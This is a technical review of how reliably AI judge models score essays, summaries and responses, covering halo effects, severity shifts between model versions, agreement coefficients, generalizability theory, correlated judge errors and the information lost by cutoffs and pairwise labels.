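Averaging repeated runs made the scores steadier but not as accurate as a person's. The best judge's error was smaller than the difference between the two human raters on only one of the four English sets.

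### Halo between criteria

A judge that scores several criteria may let its general impression of a response affect every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Separate scores then become less informative, since a weak argument can lower the score for grammar. The halo effect also violates the many-facet model's assumption that errors are unrelated, and the model's fit to the essay scores showed strong dependence of this kind. The author therefore treated the model as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

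Good writers tend to do well on several criteria, so a correlation between the scores isn't enough to show a halo effect. The study measured the correlation between what remained of each score after subtracting the model's prediction. On the Portuguese essays, this correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and the planned comparison suggested that AI judges had a stronger halo effect than people.

That comparison used different essays and criteria for the judges and the people. When both scored the same traits of the same English essays, the difference between them reversed. On one essay set, the judges' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' values ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the human raters' were 0.53 and 0.59. The author made the second comparison after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

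Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges, and five of the six improved. This takes five calls per essay instead of one.

### When a model update changes the scores

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change its severity. On the Portuguese essays, all five version changes had an effect larger than chance would explain.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
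|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. The two Claude Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a user can't predict the next change from the last one. The study used models hosted on one platform, and changes to the hosting software may have contributed to the differences.

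Agreement with people changed measurably in four of the five updates, contrary to the prediction that only severity would change. Checking agreement can therefore reveal an update, but not whether the new judge is stricter. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes in severity with a probability of at least 86%. The small change between the Opus models required about 100 essays.

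### Calibrating a judge on human-scored essays

The simplest way to calibrate a judge is to have it score essays that people have already scored, then subtract its average error from its later scores. In tests on other Portuguese essays, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scores reduced it to 154, but the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

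Calibration makes a larger difference when scores are converted to pass or fail. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges, failed 56% of all essays despite human scores high enough to pass. Calibration on 100 essays reduced these false fails to 10%, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%. In total, the share of essays misclassified fell from 57% to 26%. Calibration removed most of the judge's general severity, but not its disagreement with the human scores on individual essays.

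This calculation uses the human scores as the standard, so some of the remaining errors may be the human raters'. Users should repeat the calibration for a different essay topic or rubric. Some judges' severity changed substantially when they gave the same essays a single overall score instead of scoring five separate criteria.

### Severity that depends on the content

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the many-facet model to study nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for killing a group. A higher rating meant more hateful, so a severe rater in this study gives low ratings and flags fewer comments.

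The researchers fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from 11,143 human annotators, which put the models on the same scale as people. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52).

The models' severity depended on which group a comment was about. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, severity differed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised the severity of the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal almost halved the odds of choosing a rating over the next lower one.

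Some of the rating categories also failed to work as a scale. In the many-facet model, the thresholds should rise with the score. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the one for "agree", there is no level of hatefulness at which "agree" is the most likely answer. Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order in several questions, most clearly those about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models' ratings still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758.

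The usual remedy is to merge neighboring categories. Human annotators had caused similar disorder on the genocide question, and its five answers were reduced to two. Merging them lost little usable information about order, because the five answers weren't functioning as five ordered steps.

### Disagreement that remains after correcting for severity

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) with eight human raters on SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The researchers fitted one many-facet model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings, which gave two estimates of each summary's quality, both corrected for severity. The rank correlation between the estimates was only 0.37, but it rose to 0.69 with just the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges.

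The researchers then measured the average gap between the actual scores and the model's predictions for each summary and criterion. A large gap means that the raters disagreed or behaved in a way the model can't explain. Judges and people had large gaps in mostly different cases, and the rank correlation between their gaps was only 0.09. It was also 0.09 with the expert raters and larger judges.

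Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its gap was above that group's median. For consistency with the source, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for the people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for the people. They suggest that language models find it particularly difficult to check claims against a source, while people apply more varied standards to coherence. Someone using similar judges might therefore send more of the consistency ratings to a person for review.

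The researchers checked that both groups used all five scores. But their method forced the thresholds to be in order, so it couldn't have revealed the kind of disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

### Why severity matters at a cutoff but cancels in a comparison

With a fixed cutoff, a stricter judge has the same effect as a worse response. In the simplest Rasch model, which has only pass and fail, the log-odds of passing are θ − s − c, where θ is the response's quality, s is the judge's severity and c is the difficulty of passing, so raising s by 1 lowers the log-odds as much as lowering θ by 1.

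Now suppose the judge assesses responses A and B and passes exactly one of them. The odds that it passed A rather than B are

$$\frac{e^{\theta_A - s - c}}{e^{\theta_B - s - c}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

Both s and c cancel, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with latent quality in place of the reward. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) notes that, for this reason, education researchers interpret the Bradley–Terry model as a conditional form of the Rasch model.

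In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) make the same argument about examiners who compare two pieces of student work. It doesn't matter where an examiner would place each piece on a scale, as long as they can see the difference between the two.

When the same judge rates two responses, comparing them removes only the severity that applies equally to both. If the judge is harsher on one writing style or topic, that bias remains. Direct comparison can also introduce errors, such as a preference for whichever response comes first.

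Severity also cancels out less completely when the preference comes from two separate ratings, because scores can't go past the ends of the scale. Suppose the lenient and strict judges from the earlier example rate two responses with qualities of 1 and 2. The lenient judge gives them the same score 52% of the time, usually because both get a 5, the top score. The strict judge gives fewer 5s and ties them only 24% of the time. If training discards ties, the lenient judge's ratings will yield fewer usable preferences from the same responses.

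## Measuring agreement between judge models

A strict judge and a lenient one can rank every response the same way without ever giving the same score. Whether that counts as agreement depends on what the scores are for, and the common measures of agreement differ in what they treat as disagreement.

### What each coefficient counts as disagreement

In this invented example, judge B always scores one point below judge A.

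| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses that both judges score identically, which is 0% here. A looser version counts scores within one point of each other as agreement, which gives 100%. Neither version corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance.

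The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the order of the scores. The constant gap between the judges doesn't affect any of the three, so they all equal 1 in this example.

Cohen's kappa compares the judges' agreement with the agreement expected if each kept its own mix of scores but assigned them at random. Unweighted kappa counts 5 against 4 and 5 against 1 as equal disagreements, and is −0.23 here. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps count for more, usually by squaring them. The average squared gap between A and B is 1, compared with 3.5 expected under random assignment, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

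Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with chance, but it estimates chance disagreement from all the judges' scores pooled together. It works with any number of judges and with missing scores. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. In this example, alpha is 0.69 with squared differences and 0.71 with an ordinal distance, which depends on how many scores lie between the two categories. Han and Kim used the ordinal distance for 3-point and 5-point scales and a simple same-or-different distance for binary ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also recommends ordinal alpha when three judges score every response from 1 to 5.

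The consistency form of the ICC also gives 1, but the absolute-agreement form counts B's severity as error. The responses have a variance of 1.43 and the judges' severity has a variance of 0.5, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.43/(1.43 + 0.5), or 0.74. Even the consistency form can be lower than a Pearson correlation, because it falls if one judge uses a narrower range of scores than the other.

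Pearson correlation ignores differences in judges' severity and alpha doesn't, so comparing the two helps show how much of the disagreement comes from severity. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges scored 300 items from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores only 59% of the time, but alpha was 0.82 and the average Pearson correlation was 0.83. Because the two coefficients were so close, the judges can't have differed much in severity.

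Comparing alpha with the Spearman correlation can also show whether judges differ only in severity or also in how they rank the answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score 200 answers on each of several metrics. For a metric called noise sensitivity, alpha was only 0.42. The Spearman correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, so the judges disagreed about the order of the answers too, and correcting for severity would not have helped much.

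### The same scores after a cutoff

Suppose a user passes every response with a score of 4 or more. Judge A passes responses 5 to 8, and judge B passes only 7 and 8.

| Measure | Scores from 1 to 5 | Pass or fail, cutoff at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 75% |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.69 | 0.50 |
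| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Making the ratings binary raises percent agreement because a one-point gap between the judges' scores then affects the verdict on only the two responses that fall between their effective standards. The correlation falls because the judges give those two responses opposite verdicts, even though they rank all eight in the same order. Someone who saw only the binary verdicts might conclude that the judges have different views of quality.

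The result also depends on the cutoff. Cutoffs at 3 and 4 give the same coefficients. With a cutoff at 5, judge A passes two responses and judge B passes none. Percent agreement is still 75%, but kappa falls to 0 and the correlation is undefined, because all of B's verdicts are the same. A user who still has the scores can make the verdicts match perfectly by keeping the cutoff at 4 for A and lowering it to 3 for B.

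### Which metrics to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed how 24 papers about AI judges reported agreement. They point out that on binary verdicts the Pearson, Spearman and tie-corrected Kendall correlations are the same number, also called the phi coefficient or Matthews correlation coefficient. A paper that reports several of them may seem to have independent evidence when it has calculated the same statistic several times.

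Kappa also reflects whether the two raters pass the same share of responses. It equals phi only when they do, and is otherwise closer to zero. In the example, A passes 50% and B passes 25%, so kappa (0.50) is lower than phi (0.58). Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa next to the percentage of matching verdicts. In a case they give, 10 of 100 responses meet a criterion. A judge that finds five of them and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate, with a kappa of 0.64, while one that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, with a kappa of 0.

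None of these numbers shows which judge is stricter. If B had passed two responses that A failed, rather than the reverse, every coefficient would be the same. The simplest solution is to print the four counts: two responses passed by both judges, four failed by both, two passed only by A, and none passed only by B.

A single agreement figure can also hide differences between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion that most responses meet (kappa 0.9) and a hard one that few meet (kappa 0.2). Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55, while pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85. Studies should also report how often the judge refused to answer, because a kappa of 0.7 means less if the judge declined to assess 40% of the responses.

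The proofs cover only binary verdicts. On a 1–5 scale, the correlations are no longer identical, and the paper suggests weighted kappa or another coefficient that accounts for order. A user who plans to apply one cutoff to several judges should choose a coefficient that counts differences in the judges' severity, but a correlation may be enough for a user who only needs each judge's ranking.

Chance-corrected coefficients become hard to interpret when nearly all the scores are the same. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants in transit kiosks, two people checked 100 scores on a 0–2 scale. One gave the top score 89 times and the other 78 times. They agreed on 76% of the items, but weighted kappa was 0.25 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.46). Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.89.

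Two people who assigned top scores at random, as often as these raters did, would both give one on 69% of the items. The low kappa therefore correctly indicates that these items provide little evidence that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, though it doesn't show that they can't. The paper instead calls the low kappa an artefact of the skewed scores. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement among AI judges of safety, and recommends reporting both.

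### Separating the sources of variation

An agreement coefficient doesn't show whether disagreement comes from the judges, the prompt or chance. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates how much each of these contributes. Several judges score the same responses, using several versions of the prompt and running each version more than once. An analysis of variance then divides the variation in scores among these sources.

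*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of model, chat template, rubric, sampling settings, serving software and the program that extracts the verdict, so changing any of these creates a new judge. Anyone planning a study of agreement between judges has to choose which components to vary, because the study can't estimate the effect of a component it holds fixed.

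Suppose a study produces these estimates, expressed as shares of the variance of a single score:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between responses | 0.60 |
| Severity of the judges | 0.15 |
| Judges' disagreements about particular responses | 0.12 |
| Prompt wording that raises or lowers all scores | 0.05 |
| Repeated runs | 0.08 |

The reliability of an average score is then

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \dfrac{\sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{rj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n}}$$

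The variances, in the table's order, are $\sigma^2_r$ for responses, $\sigma^2_j$ for severity, $\sigma^2_{rj}$ for disagreements about particular responses, $\sigma^2_p$ for prompts and $\sigma^2_e$ for runs. There are $n_j$ judges, $n_p$ prompts and $n$ ratings of each response in total. Each kind of error shrinks only if the user averages over its source.

| Ratings of each response | Reliability of the score itself | Reliability of the ranking |
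|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Three judges, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Three judges, each with a different prompt | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Nine judges, same prompt | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The second column matters if the user will compare each score with a fixed cutoff. The third column leaves out severity and prompt wording, which don't change how the responses rank when every response gets the same judges and prompts. The two columns correspond to the two forms of the ICC.

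With these numbers, most of the error comes from the choice of judge, so running three different judges once each is better than running one judge three times. Going from one judge to three raises the reliability of the score from 0.60 to 0.78, but going from three to nine raises it only to 0.87. Adding more judges could not raise it above 0.92, because they would all use the same prompt.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, by Louis Yiven Zhu, argues in particular for varying the wording of the scoring instruction. In a pilot with 20 responses, a judge gave identical scores in two runs, so repeating the test suggested perfect reliability whether the judge was good or bad. In simulations of a judge whose scores changed only with the wording, studies with 210 responses and three wordings gave an average reliability of 0.865. But three wordings are too few for a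 precise estimate, since the middle 90% of the simulated studies gave values from 0.667 to 0.988.

### A coefficient that describes the responses

Reliability depends on the responses as well as the judge. Zhu shows how large this effect can be with the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a measure of internal consistency for checklists:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

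Here K is the number of items on the checklist, $p_j$ is the share of responses that meet item j, and $s^2$ is the variance of the responses' total scores. The coefficient is about 0 if meeting one item is unrelated to meeting the others. It rises when some responses meet most of the items and others meet few.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain, so the correct verdicts were known without human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and produced usable output for 180 of them, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

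The match was partly a coincidence. If errors had occurred independently at the judge's rates, they would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470. But Haiku's errors tended to occur in the same responses, which made the totals vary more and raised the coefficient again. With answers to only 13 questions left, the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients ran from −0.073 to 0.074.

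A simulation separated the effect of the responses on KR-20 from the effect of judge error. Each response had a set probability of containing any given claim. This probability was 50% for every response in the narrowest set and ranged from 10% to 90% in the widest. The table gives the average KR-20 at different rates of judge error.

| Probability that a response contains a claim | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
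|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every response | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

At the error rate measured for Haiku, changing only the set of responses moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate on the widest set had about the same coefficient (0.457) as a judge with a 10% error rate on the next widest (0.451). Range restriction caused these results, and it also affected the reliability of Li, Zhao and colleagues' panel of judges.

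Users with correct labels for some of the responses can also calculate the coefficient on those labels and report both values. Zhu also recommends reporting the two error rates separately, which gives far more information about the judge. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

### How far the objection reaches

Zhu applies the same argument to the minimum marginal reliability of 0.7 that Junhyuk Choi and colleagues used in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. A judge could meet that threshold on one set of responses and fail to meet it on another.

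The objection is a convincing argument against fixed thresholds and comparisons between tasks. For example, the low values for understandability may be due more to the dialogue than to the judges.

This objection is much weaker against comparisons between judges on the same criterion. All seven judges scored the same responses, so the choice of summaries alone can't explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.91 on consistency with the source. The judge with the higher value still may not be the more accurate one, because repeating the same mistakes can raise reliability. Zhu also acknowledges that varying the prompt measured something about the judges themselves.

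The size of the problem in Choi and colleagues' data is unknown. Zhu demonstrated the problem using a different coefficient, a single judge and constructed answers, and did not recalculate marginal reliability on error-free scores.

### Shared errors

Generalizability theory's prediction about adding judges doesn't account for biases that every judge shares. Like the many-facet Rasch model, the theory treats a shared bias as a difference between responses. In the invented study above, a third of the 0.60 attributed to responses could be a shared preference for length. Adding judges would still push the estimated reliability of the ranking towards 1, even though a third of the variation in the average scores would reflect that preference rather than quality.

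Measuring shared errors requires some standard of correctness, such as human labels. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of n judges' errors then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judges would have achieved the same variance with a panel of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The effective number of judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.44, nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. Five count as 1.8, and no number of judges can count as more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Good judges' scores should correlate highly, because they respond to the same real differences in quality.

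*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges took four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. The correct answer in these three tests was the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each judge got a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, and r was the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged over all pairs of judges.

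| Test (1,000 items each) | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last column come from simulations in which the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

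Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop them from making similar errors. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors on MNLI, with a correlation of 0.603, and models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different ones. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI by only 0.2 percentage points.

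Ambiguous items can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because judges that choose the same defensible minority answer are all counted as wrong. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. The comparison with the best single judge is weaker evidence against panels than it looks, since a user without correct labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

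The figure of two effective votes applies only to these judges' right and wrong verdicts on these tests, not to graded ratings. The six small judges in *JudgeMoE* gave graded ratings, and their error correlation of 0.78 would make them equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. A panel can still be useful for other reasons, such as reducing the effect of one judge's severity on an absolute score.

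### Single responses and model averages

Judges can agree poorly about single responses and still agree about which models are better on average. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three AI judges each rated every response on five traits, except those from their own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the responses. The first column of figures in the table is the absolute-agreement ICC among people who rated the same response. The second is the reliability of the models' average human ratings, and the third is the correlation between those averages and the AI judges' averages.

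| Trait | People's agreement on single responses | Reliability of people's model averages | Correlation of people's and AI judges' model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The correlation between people and AI judges averaged 0.51 over the five traits (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66), even though people agreed only weakly with each other about single responses. Each model's average came from a median of 37 human ratings, so much of the random error canceled out. The difference between the first and last columns isn't purely an effect of averaging, because one compares people with each other and the other compares people with AI judges.

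In the first two columns, which both concern people, averaging raised reliability for four traits but lowered it for verbosity, from 0.42 to 0.31. One possible reason is range restriction among the models. Responses to different prompts can vary greatly in how wordy they seem, while the models' averages may be quite similar.

The three AI judges agreed much more on some traits than on others. On individual responses rated by all three, their ICC was 0.819 for guardedness and 0.612 for verbosity, but for deference the average correlation between two judges was only 0.324. Scores that noisy can still be used to rank models if they are averaged over enough responses. Averaging doesn't help when the scores are used to choose between two responses for training, because each choice depends on the ratings of those two responses.

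Averaging also leaves shared biases in place. The AI judges' average verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People were asked about the same statements but seem to have partly separated wordiness from length.

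## What a cutoff discards, in theory

With a cutoff at 4, the earlier ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2 become three passes and one fail. One measure of the loss is entropy, the average uncertainty about a score before seeing it. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

If one of the four responses is picked at random, its score is 5 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, so the score has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The response passes the cutoff with probability 3/4, so the pass/fail label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The cutoff therefore discards 0.69 bits, which is the information that distinguishes the 5 from the two 4s. A pass/fail label never carries more than 1 bit, and it carries that much only if exactly half of the responses pass.

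Entropy is a crude measure because it counts noise as information. A judge that picked one of five scores at random would produce 2.3 bits per rating. A cutoff would discard more than half of those bits, but none of them held any information about the responses. Entropy also ignores the distance between scores, so ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 1 have the same entropy, 1.5 bits, as ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3. A more useful measure is how much a cutoff weakens the relationship between the ratings and something else, such as human judgments.

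### How a split weakens a correlation

Suppose a judge's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of r with human ratings. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that replacing the scores with pass or fail multiplies r by

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here p is the share of responses that pass, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff. The numerator is the covariance between a standardized score and its label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and the denominator is the label's standard deviation. The fraction is therefore the correlation between the score and its label. Since the label depends only on the score, the label's correlation with the human ratings is this fraction times r.

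If half of the responses pass, h is 0.399 and the multiplier is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. The loss grows as the split becomes more uneven.

| Split | Multiplier | Multiplier squared | A correlation of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.798 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| 69/31 | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.46 |
| 84/16 | 0.662 | 0.439 | 0.40 |
| 90/10 | 0.585 | 0.342 | 0.35 |
| 93/7 | 0.519 | 0.269 | 0.31 |

The lower rows apply to lenient judges. If a judge gives 90% of responses a 4 or 5, a cutoff at 4 splits them 90/10, and the labels explain a third of the variance that the scores could.

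Cohen also expressed the loss as wasted data. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard significance test detects the relationship 78% of the time. After a split at the median, the rate falls to 57%, the same as with 50 cases and the original scores. To reach a detection rate of 80%, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores or 133 with the split ones.

The human ratings may be binary too. When both variables are split at the median, a correlation of r becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π, as MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) point out in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. Cohen had wrongly assumed that the multiplier for one split would apply twice, giving 0.637r. The two formulas give similar results for weak correlations, but a correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.59 rather than Cohen's 0.51. A phi coefficient of 0.59 between a judge's verdicts and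 a person's can therefore come from underlying scores that correlate at 0.80.

### Does a split remove noise?

Splitting ratings into good and bad can make them less reliable, although binary labels are often defended on the grounds that a rating too noisy to separate a 4 from a 5 can still be trusted to separate good from bad. MacCallum and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 scores with a reliability of 0.80 and splitting them at the median. Reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value of a binary score. The split hides small errors among responses far from the cutoff, but it turns small errors near the cutoff into complete reversals and discards the real differences within each group.

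Binary labels can still appear to improve a judge by chance. In the same researchers' simulations with a true correlation of 0.30, a median split raised the correlation in 24% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 4% of samples of 300. If someone validates a judge on 50 human-rated responses and finds that pass/fail labels fit better than the scores, that is weak evidence that the labels are better.

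MacCallum and colleagues accept a cutoff in two rare situations. In the first, separate statistical analysis has shown that the cases form two groups, divided at a clear point on the scale. In the second, a large share of cases sit at one extreme, such as people who smoke no cigarettes. Some criteria for judges resemble these exceptions. For example, whether an answer states the correct final number is close to a true yes-or-no question, though clarity and helpfulness usually aren't.

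The multipliers depend on the data being normally distributed. Cohen estimated that they could be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which would still leave a substantial loss. Judges' ratings can be much further from normal than that, with most responses clustered at one or two scores, so the table is only a rough guide to the loss for a given judge.

### What two to five groups keep

A cutoff is the coarsest way to group scores. Cox (1957) asked how to condense a variable into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. Eubank (1982) explains in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that this amounts to choosing groups so that the values within each vary as little as possible.

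Dividing a normally distributed variable into two groups keeps at most about 64% of its variance. A standard normal variable has a variance of 1, and the best place to divide it is the middle. The average of the upper half is then √(2/π), or 0.798, and the average of the lower half is −0.798. Replacing every value with its group's average leaves a variance of 0.798², which is 2/π, or 0.637. Squaring Cohen's multiplier gives the same figure.

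Repeating the calculation with the best boundaries for more groups gives these results:

| Number of groups | Share of cases in each group | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| 5 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |

A third group recovers almost half of what two groups lose, and each further group adds less. A three-point scale would therefore keep most of the benefit of a 1–5 scale over a binary one, if the judge uses all three points.

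The thresholds in the earlier example (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) are close to the best ones for five groups. If the latent quality of the responses follows a standard normal distribution, the five scores from an error-free judge with these thresholds retain 91% of the variance in quality. Reducing the scores to two groups, 4 or above and below 4, lowers this to 58%. The five-point scale therefore loses 9 percentage points of the variance, and the cut loses another 33.

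### How much one win or loss reveals

A preference label loses information in a different way, because its value depends on how far apart the two responses are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that A beats B depends on the gap g between their rewards. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. For a single win or loss, it is

$$I(g) = \frac{(dp/dg)^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

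The second step works because the slope of the logistic curve is p(1−p). With n independent comparisons of the same two responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)).

| Gap in reward | Chance that the better response wins | Information per label | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
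| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |

When one response is much better than the other, we learn little about the size of the gap from which one won, because the better response would nearly always win whether the gap was 3 or 5. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) therefore had to assume a limit on how far apart the items could be, because without one the worst-case error of any estimate is infinite.

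The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a judge that perceives the gap between two responses with random error and reports only whether the result is above zero. If the judge reported the perceived gap itself, each observation would carry information of 1/3, whatever the true gap. The win-or-loss label therefore keeps 75% of the information when the responses are equally good, and this share falls as the gap grows, reaching 14% at a gap of 3.

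The choice of pairs also matters. Shah and colleagues found that comparing items in a chain (the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on) leads to much larger errors than comparing every possible pair, because errors accumulate along the chain. If no series of comparisons links two groups of items, the data can't place the groups on one scale. For each prompt, Zephyr's procedure kept only one of the six possible pairs, so two of the four responses had no comparison.

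### Why noise can reveal a margin

Repeated comparisons can measure the size of a gap only because the judge is inconsistent. Suppose A is actually slightly better than B and much better than D. A noisy judge might prefer A to B in 60 of 100 runs and A to D in 95, which correspond to log-odds gaps of about 0.4 and 2.9.

Suppose a program computes the labels from stored ratings of 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for D. A beats both B and D, however many times the program runs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each pair alone would push both estimated gaps towards infinity, because no finite gap makes a win certain. Rerunning the program adds no information, since each run compares the same ratings.

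Comparisons with other responses can restore part of the scale. If A beats 90 of 100 other answers to the prompt and B beats 55, many answers lie between them. This gives their ranks but not how far apart they are in quality, unless the user assumes something about how quality is distributed. With four responses to a prompt, as in UltraFeedback, ranks give very little information about distance.

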